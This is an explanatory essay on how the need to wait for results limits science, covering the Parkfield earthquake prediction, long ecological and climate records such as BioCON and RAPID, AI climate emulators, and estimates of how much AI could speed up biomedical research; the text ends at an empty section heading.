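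Astronomers have to wait for T Coronae Borealis only if they want to study that system, because other systems produce this type of explosion too. RS Ophiuchi, another white dwarf paired with a red giant, erupted in 2006 and 2021, and one white dwarf in Andromeda erupts about once a year.

Visiting a distant planet also takes a long time, partly because of engineering limits. Voyager 2 took 12 years to reach Neptune, whereas light takes about four hours. With unlimited money, engineers could build larger rockets and get there sooner. But a faster craft is harder to stop. New Horizons reached Pluto in nine and a half years but could only fly past, because it couldn't carry enough fuel to slow down into orbit. Voyager 2 also relied on a gravitational push from each giant planet it passed, and the planets line up for that route only about once in 175 years.

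### Nineteen years at Parkfield

Parkfield is a tiny settlement on California's San Andreas fault. To the northwest, the two sides of the fault slide past each other steadily. To the southeast, they are stuck and move only in great earthquakes. The stretch in between, about 25 kilometres long, had earthquakes of about magnitude 6 in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The last two started in the same place and were the same size, and each came 17 minutes after a magnitude 5.1 shock.

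Two scientists at the US Geological Survey (USGS) used this pattern to predict the next earthquake (Bakun and Lindh, 1985, *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*). The gaps between earthquakes averaged 21.9 years, but the last two were 12 and 32 years. To explain this, they used a model in which the fault must break when the stress on it reaches a fixed limit. Another shock could make it break early, but it could never break late. On this view, the 1934 earthquake came about a decade early and the 1966 one came on schedule. They left out 1934, fitted a line through the other dates, and predicted an earthquake in January 1988, with a 95% chance that it would come within about five years of then.

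The narrow range depended on leaving out 1934. Treating all five gaps as ordinary variation around an average would have given a range from about 1966 to 2010 at the same confidence level. That range would have been a poor basis for planning an experiment, but it would have summarized the five gaps more fairly.

The USGS and the state of California each spent $1 million to begin covering the area with instruments. According to USGS's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, 1993 and Beyond* (1993), the network grew to include seismometers, strain gauges in boreholes, water wells, magnetic sensors and a laser that measured small movements across the fault. The scientists also set up a public alert system and issued its highest alert once, in October 1992, after a magnitude 4.5 shock. They estimated a 37% chance that the main earthquake would follow within 72 hours. The earthquake didn't come, and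 the prediction expired a few months later.

An official working group concluded that the model had been too simple. Ground measurements showed that the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes differed more than the model allowed, and a search of old records found ten previously unrecognised shocks of magnitude 5.5 or more within 100 kilometres. The group said the original calculation should have included the chance that the model was wrong. It put the probability of an earthquake at about 10% a year and recommended continuing, since most of the equipment was already in place.

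The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, 19 years after the prediction, with a magnitude of 6.0. If the chance of an earthquake had been 10% every year from the start of 1993, the chance of waiting that long would have been about 30%, so the date was unremarkable. CISN's *Comparison with the forecast*, from California's seismic network, reports that the earthquake broke the same section of fault as the previous three, but in the opposite direction, from southeast to northwest. It had no foreshocks, even very small ones.

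Instruments had never before recorded an earthquake of this size from so close and in such detail. Most importantly, they detected no obvious warning. People had noticed fresh cracks in the ground before the 1966 earthquake, and a pipeline across the fault had broken nine hours before it. Both encouraged hopes that a fault starts to slip before it breaks. In 2004, sensitive strain gauges in the right place recorded nothing clear enough to base a prediction on.

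Seismologists disagree about how badly the prediction failed. CISN counts the location and size as successes and says that by current models the earthquake wasn't late. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argue that the prediction got more than the timing wrong, and that an earthquake loosely matching the description was reasonably likely to happen by chance. They also say that the idea behind the prediction, that each section of a fault repeats its own typical earthquake, has failed in broader tests. On either account, Parkfield could still have been a good place to wait, even though nobody knew how long the wait would be.

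Putting instruments on more faults could have recorded an earthquake sooner, though adding more at Parkfield wouldn't have made the earthquake there happen any earlier. Bakun and Lindh mention a section of the nearby Calaveras fault that seems to break every 70 to 85 years. If the USGS had instrumented ten unrelated sections like it in 1985, each with a one-in-80 chance of breaking per year, the median wait for the first earthquake would have been about five and a half years. This would have cost much more, and the data would have come from whichever fault broke first.

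### Other faults, old ruptures and small blocks of rock

Seismologists can also look for evidence of past earthquakes. They dig trenches across a fault, find the layers of soil that earthquakes broke, and date plant remains in them. At one site on New Zealand's Alpine Fault, researchers found evidence of 24 earthquakes in about 8,000 years, or about one every 330 years. Collecting a similar record by monitoring the fault from now on would take thousands of years. The Alpine Fault record gives a much better estimate of the average time between earthquakes than Parkfield's six dates did, but soil layers can't preserve the small movements in the hours before an earthquake, which a short-term prediction would need.

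Pooling earthquakes from around the world can supply those hours. About 15 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more happen each year. In 2023, Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet combined satellite positioning data from before 90 large earthquakes and reported that faults seemed to begin slipping about two hours in advance. The signal was too faint to see in any single earthquake. Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard then found that it largely disappeared when they removed errors shared by neighbouring stations. Pooling makes weak signals easier to see, along with weak errors that affect many of the records.

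Some faults also break more often. On the Gofar fault, under the eastern Pacific, earthquakes of about magnitude 6 recur every five or six years. Scientists placed instruments on the sea floor there and recorded one in 2008, after a shorter wait than at Parkfield, California. A swarm of many thousands of small shocks came in the week before it. Parkfield had no such swarm before its 2004 earthquake, so anyone relying on the warning signs from Gofar would have failed to predict it.

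Laboratory faults are faster still. Researchers press blocks of rock together with crushed material between them and push until they slip, which can happen every few seconds. In 2017, Bertrand Rouet-Leduc and colleagues trained a machine learning model on the sounds from such an experiment, and it could estimate the time left before the next slip from a short stretch of noise. The model had many complete cycles to learn from, whereas a natural fault may go centuries between large earthquakes. Natural faults are also thousands of times longer, with uneven rock and fluids along their length, so the sound that signals a coming slip in the laboratory may be too faint to detect, or absent.

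Researchers can test whether faults are alike enough for these substitutes to work by fitting a model to all but one of the well-recorded faults and then checking it on the remaining one.

### Earthquakes hidden in old recordings

AI has so far helped most with records that seismologists already had. Seismometers run continuously, but analysts traditionally listed only the earthquakes that stood out from the noise. In 2019, Zachary Ross and colleagues searched ten years of southern Californian recordings for faint signals that matched those of known earthquakes. They found 1.81 million earthquakes, about ten times as many as in the standard catalogue. Their method needed a lot of computing but no machine learning. Neural networks can also find earthquakes that don't resemble known ones. In five weeks of recordings from Tottori in Japan, a network called Earthquake Transformer found twice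 as many earthquakes as analysts had, using less than a third of the stations. In 2025, another team used machine learning to find 86,276 earthquakes that occurred at Yellowstone between 2008 and 2022, about ten times the previous total.

The larger catalogues add less exposure than they seem to. Earthquakes of one magnitude are typically about ten times as common as those one magnitude larger, so a catalogue with ten times as many earthquakes usually means that researchers can detect earthquakes one magnitude smaller. The number of large earthquakes stays the same. The additional small earthquakes map faults in much finer detail, which is valuable in itself, but they help with prediction only if they reveal when a large one is coming.

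Using the larger Californian catalogue, Daniel Trugman and Ross reported that 72% of 46 moderate earthquakes had followed an unusual rise in small ones. Martijn van den Ende and Jean-Paul Ampuero reanalysed the same data with a different statistical method and put the share at 33%, or 18% after allowing for ordinary changes in the background rate. Even with a far more complete record, most of these earthquakes seem to have come without a detectable warning.

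Forecasting the probability of earthquakes has been more successful than trying to predict individual ones. The standard method, called ETAS, assumes that each earthquake temporarily raises the chance of others nearby, and that larger ones raise it more. It works well for aftershocks. In 2023, Kelian Dascher-Cousineau and colleagues reported that a neural network called RECAST did better than ETAS when it had more than about 10,000 earthquakes to learn from. In EarthquakeNPP, a broader comparison published the following year, none of the neural models tested beat ETAS. Larger earthquake catalogues may eventually favour the neural models.

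Checking the forecasts takes time too. Testing a model meant for only one fault might require waiting a century for a single large earthquake, while a model meant for every fault can be tested against about 15 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more in its first year.

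## Can records and simulation replace new years? Ecology and climate

Grasslands, forests and climates change slowly, and weather hides much of the change while it is happening. Climate scientists also have only one Earth, so they can't save time by observing many at once. Researchers can instead study other places, traces of the past or simulations, but all three methods depend on long records, either as source data or as a check.

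### What long records revealed

In March 1958 the American chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide in the air on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. The first readings were about 313 parts per million (ppm), and in May 2025 the level passed 430 ppm. Keeling needed only about two years of data, mostly from the South Pole, to report that the level was rising, because it is very steady at such remote sites. It took decades of data to show that the yearly rise had grown, from about 0.8 ppm in the 1960s to about 2.4 ppm in the 2010s, and that the seasonal swing had grown too, which suggests that northern plants now take up more carbon each summer.

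Rothamsted, a research station north of London, has grown wheat on a field called Broadbalk since 1843. Some strips get manure, some get chemical fertiliser and one gets nothing. Organic matter in the manured soil rose quickly at first and was still rising slowly a century later, so a ten-year trial would have overestimated the long-run rate. Rothamsted also stores dried grain, straw and soil. In 2005 researchers extracted the DNA of two wheat diseases from samples going back to the 1840s and found that the balance between them had changed with Britain's sulphur dioxide pollution. The stored samples gave the researchers 160 years of data without further waiting, even though DNA was unknown in 1843.

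At Hubbard Brook, a forest in New Hampshire, scientists began collecting rain and stream water in 1963 and found the rain was strongly acidic. Rain chemistry varies so much that they needed about 18 years of measurements to show that the rain was becoming less acidic, and shorter parts of the record gave misleading trends. The streams recovered more slowly than the rain because decades of acid had washed calcium out of the soil. In 1999 the researchers spread a calcium mineral over one valley, and tree growth there recovered relative to growth in the neighboring valley.

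In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski put genetically identical *E. coli* bacteria into 12 flasks and moved a sample from each into fresh food every day. The food also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, or 15 years, one of the 12 populations began to eat the citrate. Lenski's group had frozen samples throughout the experiment, so they could rerun evolution from different points. Citrate use evolved again only from bacteria frozen after about 20,000 generations. Earlier mutations had apparently made the final step more likely.

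In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues got citrate eaters much sooner, within as few as 12 generations, by growing *E. coli* with citrate as almost the only food. A researcher who knows which outcome to look for can often design a quicker experiment for it. Lenski wasn't looking for citrate use, and his experiment also showed that bacteria in a constant environment were still improving after 50,000 generations, a finding that does need a long experiment. His group also found that a simple curve fitted to the first 20,000 generations predicted the later improvement well, so some of that long record could have been forecast.

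### Twenty years of extra carbon dioxide

The clearest case of a misleading early result comes from BioCON, a grassland experiment in Minnesota. Since 1998, its researchers have raised the carbon dioxide level by 180 ppm over open-air plots where plants grow in ordinary soil.

Theory firmly predicted that extra carbon dioxide would speed the growth of C3 grasses but do little for C4 grasses. C3 plants, which include most plants, capture carbon with an enzyme that also reacts with oxygen, which wastes some of the carbon. Extra carbon dioxide reduces this waste. C4 plants, such as maize and many prairie grasses, already concentrate carbon dioxide inside their leaves. Reviews of earlier experiments supported this prediction, but most of those experiments had lasted less than a year in pots or at most three years in fields.

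In *Unexpected reversal of C3 versus C4 grass response to elevated CO2*, Reich, Hobbie and colleagues report 20 years of results from 88 plots. Each plot held one or four species, all C3 or all C4 grasses, with or without extra carbon dioxide and with or without extra nitrogen. The researchers sampled the plants and their roots every year.

| Years of treatment | Effect of extra carbon dioxide on C3 grasses | Effect on C4 grasses |
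|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | about +20% | −2% |
| 6 to 10 | about +20% | about +7% |
| 11 to 15 | +10% | about +7% |
| 16 to 20 | −2% | +31% |

In a 20-year field experiment, elevated CO2 increased the biomass of C3 grasses by 20% and of C4 grasses by 1% over the first 12 years, as expected from textbook theory. Over the next eight years, it reduced C3 biomass by 2% and increased C4 biomass by 24%. With more plots, ecologists would have measured the early pattern more precisely and been more confident in it.

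Leaf measurements showed no matching change in photosynthesis, and differences in temperature and rainfall between years didn't explain the reversal. Soil nitrogen explained part of it. Extra carbon dioxide at first raised the rate at which nitrogen became available in C3 plots and later lowered it, while the opposite happened in C4 plots. Why the soils behaved like this is still unknown. Two critics, Wolf and Ziska, argued that the soil and the choice of species could account for the result. In *Response to comment on "Unexpected reversal of C3 versus C4 grass response"* (2018), the BioCON team agreed that this fitted their own interpretation, but denied that it justified keeping the old rule. This matters for anyone hoping to replace long experiments with simulation, because many climate models predict vegetation partly from how C3 and C4 leaves work. If the soil can overturn that prediction,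 modellers need to know how soils change over decades.

A second result from the same site also reversed. Nitrogen pollution reduces the number of plant species in a grassland, and a ten-year report from BioCON found that extra carbon dioxide halved the loss, from 16% to 8%. *High CO2 dampens then amplifies N-induced diversity loss over 24 years*, by Reich, Mohanbabu and colleagues, reports that the extra carbon dioxide later made the loss worse. In the last eight years, added nitrogen cut the number of species by 7% in normal air and by 19% in enriched air, because the two treatments together produced taller, denser growth that shaded out the smaller plants. *The effect of diversity on disease reverses from dilution to amplification* reports a third reversal, in how plant diversity affects a rust fungus on one of the grasses.

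BioCON is one site with a limited set of species, and its researchers weed out any others. Reich and colleagues say they can't tell how widely the changes in diversity apply, because almost no comparable data exist. In another long experiment, which also warmed the plots, C4 grasses did better after three years, but C3 grasses did better after six. So other grasslands may not change at year 12, or in the same direction. It is safer to conclude that three years of data, and sometimes ten, are too few to show even the direction of the effect.

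### How many years a trend takes

When researchers want to know whether something is steadily rising or falling, they can estimate the wait in advance. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give a formula for monthly measurements:

years needed ≈ [3.3 × (σ/|ω|) × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))]^(2/3)

- ω is the trend, in units per year.
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise, meaning how far monthly values typically stray from the trend line once the seasonal cycle is removed.
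- φ is the autocorrelation, or how strongly one month's noise resembles the last month's. It is 0 if the months are unrelated and close to 1 if unusual conditions persist.

The formula comes from the uncertainty in a fitted trend line, which is about σ × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)) divided by *n* to the power 3/2, where *n* is the number of years. Uncertainty shrinks this fast because a longer record has more data points and also gives the trend more time to move away from its starting point. Researchers usually accept a trend as real when it is at least twice its uncertainty. To have a 90% chance of passing that test, the true trend has to be about 3.3 times the uncertainty, and solving for *n* gives the formula.

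Suppose the noise is 0.2 units, the trend is 0.02 units a year and φ is 0.6. Then σ/ω is 10, the square root is 2, and the wait is 66^(2/3), or about 16 years. Halving the noise cuts the wait to about ten years, and cutting the noise to a tenth reduces it to about three and a half years. The values of σ and φ have to come from monthly data. If the same values came from yearly averages, the formula would still give 16 years, but the true wait would be about 37.

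AI can help here by modelling part of the noise so that it can be subtracted. A simple version of this worked for acid rain. Heavy rain dilutes the sulphate in it, and Oehlert (1994), in *The Ability of Wet Deposition Networks to Detect Temporal Trends*, found that adjusting for the amount of rain made trends much easier to detect. He expected that a 30% fall in sulphate in the eastern United States by 2005 would be detectable by about 1997, but that measuring its size accurately would take several more years.

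The formula's accuracy depends on how well it describes the noise. Weatherhead and colleagues estimate a wait of about 14 years for a Japanese ozone record, but with only two years of data to estimate φ, the plausible range would be nine to 20 years. Some natural swings also last longer than a month-to-month correlation can capture. Climate Data Guide's *Trend Analysis* notes that the global temperature record since 1850 contains cooling spells of 10 to 15 years within a clear warming trend. Cohn and Lins (2005), in *Naturally Trendy*, stress that the statistical significance of a trend depends on subjective assumptions about the process behind the data. Researchers learn how slowly the noise can vary mainly from long records.

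### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm water north near the surface and returns cold water south at depth. Climate models predict that global warming will weaken it. Since April 2004, a line of moored instruments called RAPID, across the Atlantic at the latitude of Florida, has measured the circulation's strength. The average is about 17 sverdrups, or 17 million cubic metres of water a second.

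With rough values for this record (a decline of 1 sverdrup per decade, monthly noise of 3 sverdrups and a φ of 0.5), the formula gives about 31 years, so RAPID would have a good chance of confirming the decline by 2035. If the true decline were 0.8 sverdrups per decade, the wait would be 36 years. In 2020 Lobelle and colleagues simulated many artificial versions of the record and got a median estimate of 43 years, with a range of 29 to 67. The downward trend in the first 14 years of data was not statistically significant.

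Changes in instruments make this harder. RAPID gets part of its total from the voltage on an old telephone cable between Florida and the Bahamas, which varies as salty water flows over it through the Earth's magnetic field. In 2024 Denis Volkov and colleagues found that the conversion from voltage to flow hadn't allowed for slow changes in the magnetic field. Correcting it removed a false decline in that flow and noticeably reduced the apparent weakening of the whole circulation. The correction improved 20 years of data at once, but it also delayed a clear answer, because a weaker trend takes longer to detect.

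Researchers have estimated the circulation's earlier strength from other measurements. In 2018 Levke Caesar and colleagues estimated from the pattern of sea surface temperatures that it had weakened by about 15% since the mid-twentieth century. In 2025 Jens Terhaar and colleagues used the heat passing between sea and air and found no decline since the 1960s. Both groups relied on climate models to convert these indirect measurements into a flow. Direct measurements before 2004 are too sparse to settle which method works, but a longer RAPID record could settle it.

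### Other places in place of other years

An ecologist who wants to know what a forest will look like after 3 °C of warming could study a forest that is already 3 °C warmer. This method, called space-for-time substitution, replaces decades of waiting with a field study.

Differences between places can sometimes substitute fairly well for changes over time. In 2013 Jessica Blois and colleagues tested this with fossil pollen, which shows where plants grew in eastern North America over the past 21,000 years. They built one set of models from differences between places and another from changes over time, then used both to predict how much the mix of plants had changed. The models based on place were about 72% as accurate as those based on time.

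Daniel Perret, Margaret Evans and Dov Sax (2024) used growth rings from many sites to predict how ponderosa pine, a common tree of western North America, would respond to the warming since 1980. Predictions based on comparing warm sites with cool ones were wrong in both direction and size. Predictions based on how trees at each site had responded to warm and cool years matched what happened.

One likely reason for the difference is how long living things had to adjust. Trees at a warm site descend from generations that survived there, while a tree in a warming forest must cope with the genes and neighbours it already has. Over thousands of years, species can move and populations can adapt, so differences between places become a better guide to change over time. A forest manager planning for 2060 is closer to the ponderosa pine case. Both studies needed records of change over time to check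 whether comparing places worked.

For some questions, no suitable comparison site exists. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so no ordinary grassland already has the concentration expected in 2080, and the BioCON researchers had to create it themselves.

### Ice cores and tree rings

Some of the Earth's large past climate changes left a record. Air bubbles up to 800,000 years old in Antarctic ice show that carbon dioxide stayed between roughly 170 and 300 ppm until modern times. Greenland ice shows that temperatures there repeatedly jumped by 8 °C or more within decades during the last ice age, probably because the Atlantic circulation changed. Nobody could reproduce such a jump as an experiment today, and these records are the main evidence that the climate can change so abruptly.

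The ice record is coarse because snow takes a long time to pack down and seal off the air inside it. At the dry sites with the oldest ice, a single sample mixes air from several centuries. A rise as brief as the one since 1958, followed by a fall, would appear there as a lower, wider bump. The highest carbon dioxide levels in the ice are also far below today's, so the ice can't show directly how the climate responds to 430 ppm.

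Tree rings give a much finer record, with one ring for each year, but their width depends on temperature, rainfall, soil and shade together. To estimate past temperatures from rings, researchers compare recent rings with thermometer readings. In some northern forests, ring width has tracked summer temperatures less closely since about 1960. If the same thing happened in earlier warm periods, the estimates for those periods would be too low.

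AI can help date samples, measure them faster and combine different kinds of records, but it can't recover monthly values from an ice-core bubble that mixes air from several centuries.

### A century of climate in three hours

Conventional climate models use the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and water move, which takes a lot of computing. An AI emulator is a neural network that learns to copy the results, stepping the atmosphere forward a few hours at a time. The emulator in *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) simulates about 1,500 years a day. A larger version from the same group runs about 775 years a day on a single chip, so a century takes about three hours (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026, *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*). Emulators are also stable, and ACE2 has run for thousands of simulated years without breaking down (*ACE2-NEMO*,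 2026).

This speed already helps with some questions, such as how much the climate varies by chance. Researchers can simulate the same decades hundreds of times with slightly different starting weather, then use the differences between runs to estimate the noise in a trend calculation.

Many of the networks train on reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a weather model. The usual training period starts in 1979, when satellite coverage became good, so it includes only a few decades and about 1 °C of warming. Sea temperature and carbon dioxide rose together over that period, so a network can't easily separate their effects.

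Clark and colleagues trained a version of ACE2 on a physics model's climates with one, two and four times the recent level of carbon dioxide. In tests from 2025, it did well at three times the level, which it hadn't seen, and reasonably well when the level rose gradually. When carbon dioxide quadrupled suddenly, the simulated atmosphere jumped almost at once to its final warm state, although the ocean below hadn't had time to warm, and it gained energy that had no physical source. Another version, given uniformly warmer seas, wrongly predicted that the land would cool.

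Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, compared eight AI models from six groups under common rules. The models trained on data from 1979 to 2014 (one had data up to mid-2016) and then simulated 1979 to 2024, given observed sea temperatures. Most came closer to the historical averages than a conventional physics model did, though the researchers scored them against the same data they had trained on. Several underestimated the warming from 2015 to 2024.

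The rules barred the models from using carbon dioxide as an input, because it rises so steadily that a network could use it to infer the date and memorise when each big El Niño happened. The real record contains only a handful of big El Niños, so memorising their dates could help a network much more than it would with thousands of years of training data.

In the harder test, all the seas were 2 °C or 4 °C warmer. Three of the eight models predicted that the land would cool, which is physically implausible. Two came fairly close to the physics model, in which the land warms more than the sea. Nobody has observed such a world, so the physics model is only the best available guess. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), a review from October, concludes that simulating the historical climate well is necessary but not sufficient for a credible climate model.

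Clark and colleagues fixed the earlier failures by training the emulator on more varied data. They ran nine five-year simulations with their physics model. In each one, the seas warmed by 1 °C a year while carbon dioxide jumped to a new random level every 30 days. The retrained emulator handled both warmer seas and a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, and it needed about 25% less training data than either earlier version. Because the new data came entirely from the physics model, the emulator also copies that model's errors. It saves computing time, but researchers still need observations to check whether the physics model is right about clouds or rainfall in a warmer world.

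Seasonal changes may offer a faster way to check emulators against the real world than waiting decades for new data. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) trained up to 200 small networks on cool-season data to predict monthly rainfall, then tested them on the warm season. They also trained the same designs on data from 1979 to 1988 and tested them on 2019 to 2025. In three of four regions, the designs that did better across the change of season also did better across the 40-year gap. Developers can therefore discard weak designs without waiting, though doing well across the 40 years to 2025 doesn't guarantee doing well across the next 40.

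Emulators can also be tested on past climates. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tested an ocean emulator on conditions from about 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit gave northern summers more sunlight. The emulator reproduced much of the pattern of change in the upper ocean in regions such as the tropical Pacific. However, it was compared with a physics model's simulation of that period, and the researchers deliberately chose conditions within the range of the training data. Comparing emulators with evidence from sediments and ice would be a harder test, though a limited one because that evidence is coarse.

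Weather forecasting has improved faster than climate projection because its predictions can be checked sooner. Forecasters get dozens of new cyclones to learn from every year, but a projection for 2080 can't be fully tested until then. Early AI forecasts did poorly on record-breaking weather and severe tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer models on 178 cyclones and found that those in operational use improved the forecasts in several respects.

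### Gaps that money can't fill later

Long records cost little compared with most big science, but they need continuous funding. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed a 2026 budget that would have closed the research arm of NOAA, the US agency that runs the Mauna Loa observatory. Congress rejected most of those cuts in a January 2026 spending law, but it sets funding one year at a time, so similar cuts could be proposed in each new budget. In July 2025 the US Department of Agriculture, whose Forest Service manages the Hubbard Brook forest, announced that it would merge its forest research stations into one in Colorado.

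Funding decisions have interrupted or ended records before. Keeling's series has no monthly averages for February to April 1964 because budget cuts had stopped the measurements. In 2009 the US Department of Energy ended open-air carbon dioxide experiments in forests in Tennessee and Wisconsin after about 12 years. If BioCON had stopped at the same time, ecologists would have counted its results as strong support for the old rule about C3 and C4 grasses.

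A gap in a record matters less when other instruments cover it or when the quantity changes smoothly. When lava from Mauna Loa cut off the observatory in November 2022, NOAA set up instruments on a neighbouring volcano within weeks, and many other stations also measure carbon dioxide. The 1964 gap in the Mauna Loa record is easy to bridge because the carbon dioxide level changes so smoothly. A missing year of Atlantic circulation data would be much harder to estimate. In the winter of 2009 to 2010 the flow dropped by about 30% and then largely recovered, and oceanographers might have missed most of the drop without RAPID.

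A gap also makes the data before and after it harder to compare. If a station closes for three years and reopens with new equipment, researchers may not be able to tell a real change from a difference between instruments. Weatherhead and colleagues calculate that a sudden shift in level of this kind can increase the time needed to detect a trend by 50% or more. A 50% increase would turn the 16 years in the earlier example into 24. Researchers usually guard against this by running the old and new instruments side by side for a while, which is impossible once the old one is gone.

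Lenski's bacteria are the exception because their evolution can be paused. When the pandemic closed his laboratory in March 2020, his team froze all 12 populations and restarted them months later, losing time but no data. The BioCON prairie experiment cannot be paused this way. If its carbon dioxide were switched off for five years, the soils would start to revert from the state that 20 years of treatment had produced. The interruption would be an institution-imposed delay, but even with a new grant, making up for it would take as long as the soils took to change the first time.

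## How much of science is gated by waiting

Most research projects are far shorter than BioCON, which supplied extra carbon dioxide for two decades, and many involve no experiment at all. How much waiting limits science as a whole depends on how common long waits are. Nobody seems to have measured that directly, and the closest attempt covers only biomedicine.

### A three-year project in 3.6 months

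*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, by Konstantin Hebenstreit and colleagues at the Medical University of Vienna, draws on 20 reported AI speed-ups from 16 publications in the five years to March 2025. Most were either below 3x or very large (above 10x for physical laboratory work and above 50x for cognitive work such as reading, planning and analysis). The team assumed that current AI doubles the speed of both kinds of work, and that a future AI needing almost no supervision would make cognitive work 100 times faster and physical work 25 times faster.

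Some of the small speed-ups come from experiments on consulting and writing tasks. The evidence for the large ones is weaker. One of them, 75 to 300 times, comes from comparing the eight minutes an AI system took to write a Wikipedia-style article with the 10 to 40 hours that Wikipedia editors say an article takes them. Another comes from a doctoral student who repeated years of earlier work in a week on a robotic platform, but the student already knew what to do.

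The team then estimates a project's length with a version of Amdahl's law:

total time = compressible time / acceleration factor + non-compressible time

They apply it to an invented project of 36 months, about the length of a doctorate. It has 24 months of cognitive work, 9 months of laboratory work that robots could speed up, and 3 months of biological waiting. With the largest speed-ups, the project takes

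24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months,

which is ten times faster. The three fixed months are 8% of the original project and 83% of the accelerated one. If all the other work went only twice as fast, the project would take 19.5 months, and the fixed months would be 15% of it.

The tenfold result depends mostly on the assumption that three of the 12 months of experiments are fixed, a number the team chose for illustration. The table varies that number but keeps the 12 months and the assumed speed-ups the same.

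| Fixed months | Total months with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 50× |
| 1 | 1.7 | 21× |
| 3 | 3.6 | 10× |
| 6 | 6.5 | 5.6× |
| 12 | 12.2 | 2.9× |

By contrast, doubling both speed-ups, to 200 and 50 times, would shorten the original example only from 3.6 months to 3.3.

Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out two ways of avoiding the wait: replacing experiments with simulations, and choosing experiments so well that a project needs fewer. They estimate how fast today's methods could run, so their result can't settle the dispute with people who expect AI to change those methods.

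### Eight researchers and their projects

The team also surveyed eight biomedical researchers who had led or coordinated a study published in a prominent journal. Each estimated how long every stage of one project had taken. The estimated totals averaged 72 months, twice as long as the invented project. Cognitive work took 73% of the time, and running the experiments took the other 27%.

Seven of the eight thought a 25-fold speed-up of their experiments was too optimistic. They disagreed more about how much biological and physical time limits constrain acceleration. Three called the constraint crucial, one major, two moderate, one minor and one insignificant.

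The researchers described different kinds of waiting. One wrote that drawing blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time, and another had needed to measure an intervention's effect after three months. Using more clinics could speed up the blood collection, but nobody could shorten the three months. A third said that a project had spent 12 months in the laboratory optimising the wrong thing, which a better plan might have avoided.

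Even if the eight respondents had been a random sample of biomedical researchers, the true share who would call biological time a crucial limit could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 76%. But the survey team chose people whose projects had ended in a prominent paper. The respondents had also seen a table of published speed-ups before giving their ratings, which may have influenced them. Most importantly, the survey asked how long a project team had mainly focused on each stage, not how long anyone had waited. A month in which mice aged while the team wrote code could have counted as either laboratory work or analysis.

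### Looking for a better measure

Drug companies' records show that clinical studies take longer for some diseases than others. *Pipeline progress and portfolio management of the top 30 pharma companies* reports that from 2000 to 2020, studies of drugs for the sense organs lasted 1.1 years on average, while those of drugs for cancer and the immune system lasted 3.9 years. *The Current Landscape of Clinical Trials*, which covers registered trials, gives a median of 419 days for phase 1.

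These durations include time spent finding patients as well as time spent waiting for a drug to act. South Korea requires companies to study some drugs for four or six years after approval. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* examined 24 such studies, which took 3.8 years on average. Seven overran by an average of 2.3 years because the companies had trouble enrolling patients. The 3.8-year average is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the drugs' effects appeared.

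Ecologists have recorded how long their studies last, but their figures vary. *What evidence exists on how biodiversity is affected* reports that 81% of studies on low-carbon farming and wildlife collected data for less than five years and 8% for more than eight. *What evidence exists on the effect of the main European lowland crop* reports that 33% of publications on European farmland looked at effects over more than six years. One possible reason for the difference is that a researcher can measure a long-term effect in a single summer by visiting fields that farmers changed years ago. A long experiment can also produce many publications, which raises its share of the total.

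We can't tell from these counts how long a study needed to run to answer its question. BioCON would have counted as a long study after nine years, when its results still supported the old rule about grasses. Of 56 publications in *Nature-based solutions for improving food security*, 33 gave no timeframe or reported only one year or one crop. Their questions may have been quick to answer, or the researchers may have stopped too early.

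Working hours are also a poor guide to how much of science is gated by waiting. The Biologist's *AI won’t fix a broken system* cites a former official of the US National Institutes of Health, who said that American scientists spend about 45% of their time on administration. But if that work is off the critical path, cutting it won't produce any result sooner.

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), about research in which people direct AI agents, contradicts the argument that waiting limits the pace of science. It says that literature surveys, data processing and rebuilding earlier systems for comparison take the most calendar time, and predicts that agents will cut them from weeks to days. That is plausible for computing research, which rarely has to wait for anything to grow. The supporting figures, a 55.8% speed-up on a programming task and a 14% productivity gain in customer support,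 don't measure research.

### One round, from mathematics to climate

The length of a serial round is easier to establish than the share of science gated by waiting. The table lists typical cases, and its third column gives the number of complete rounds that could run back to back in a decade.

| Kind of study | One round | Rounds in ten years | Main cause of the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof checked by computer | minutes to days | hundreds or more | computing |
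| Robotic chemistry | about 4.5 hours | over 19,000 | reactions and handling |
| Putting DNA into cells | up to a week | 500 or more | growth of bacteria and cells |
| Quick mouse experiment | 2 to 4 weeks | 130 to 260 | the animals' response and handling |
| Phase 1 drug trial | about 14 months | 8 | recruitment and follow-up |
| German trials of a new winter wheat | 3 years | 3 | growing seasons |
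| Mouse lifespan study | 3 to 4 years | 2 or 3 | ageing |
| Creep test for a steel pipe | 3.8 years | 2 | slow change in the metal |
| Average study of a cancer or immune drug | 3.9 years | 2 | recruitment and disease course |
| Grassland experiment like BioCON | more than 12 years | 0 | change in the soil |
| Trend in the Atlantic circulation | about 31 years | 0 | natural variation |

Waiting times can vary widely within a field. Viblanc and Muller‐Landau (2025), in *Insights Into Ecology, Evolution and Global Change Responses From Very Long‐Term Studies*, give generation times of hours to weeks for microbes and decades to centuries for woody plants, so two ecologists could face waits that differ a thousandfold.

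### A rough range, and what it counts

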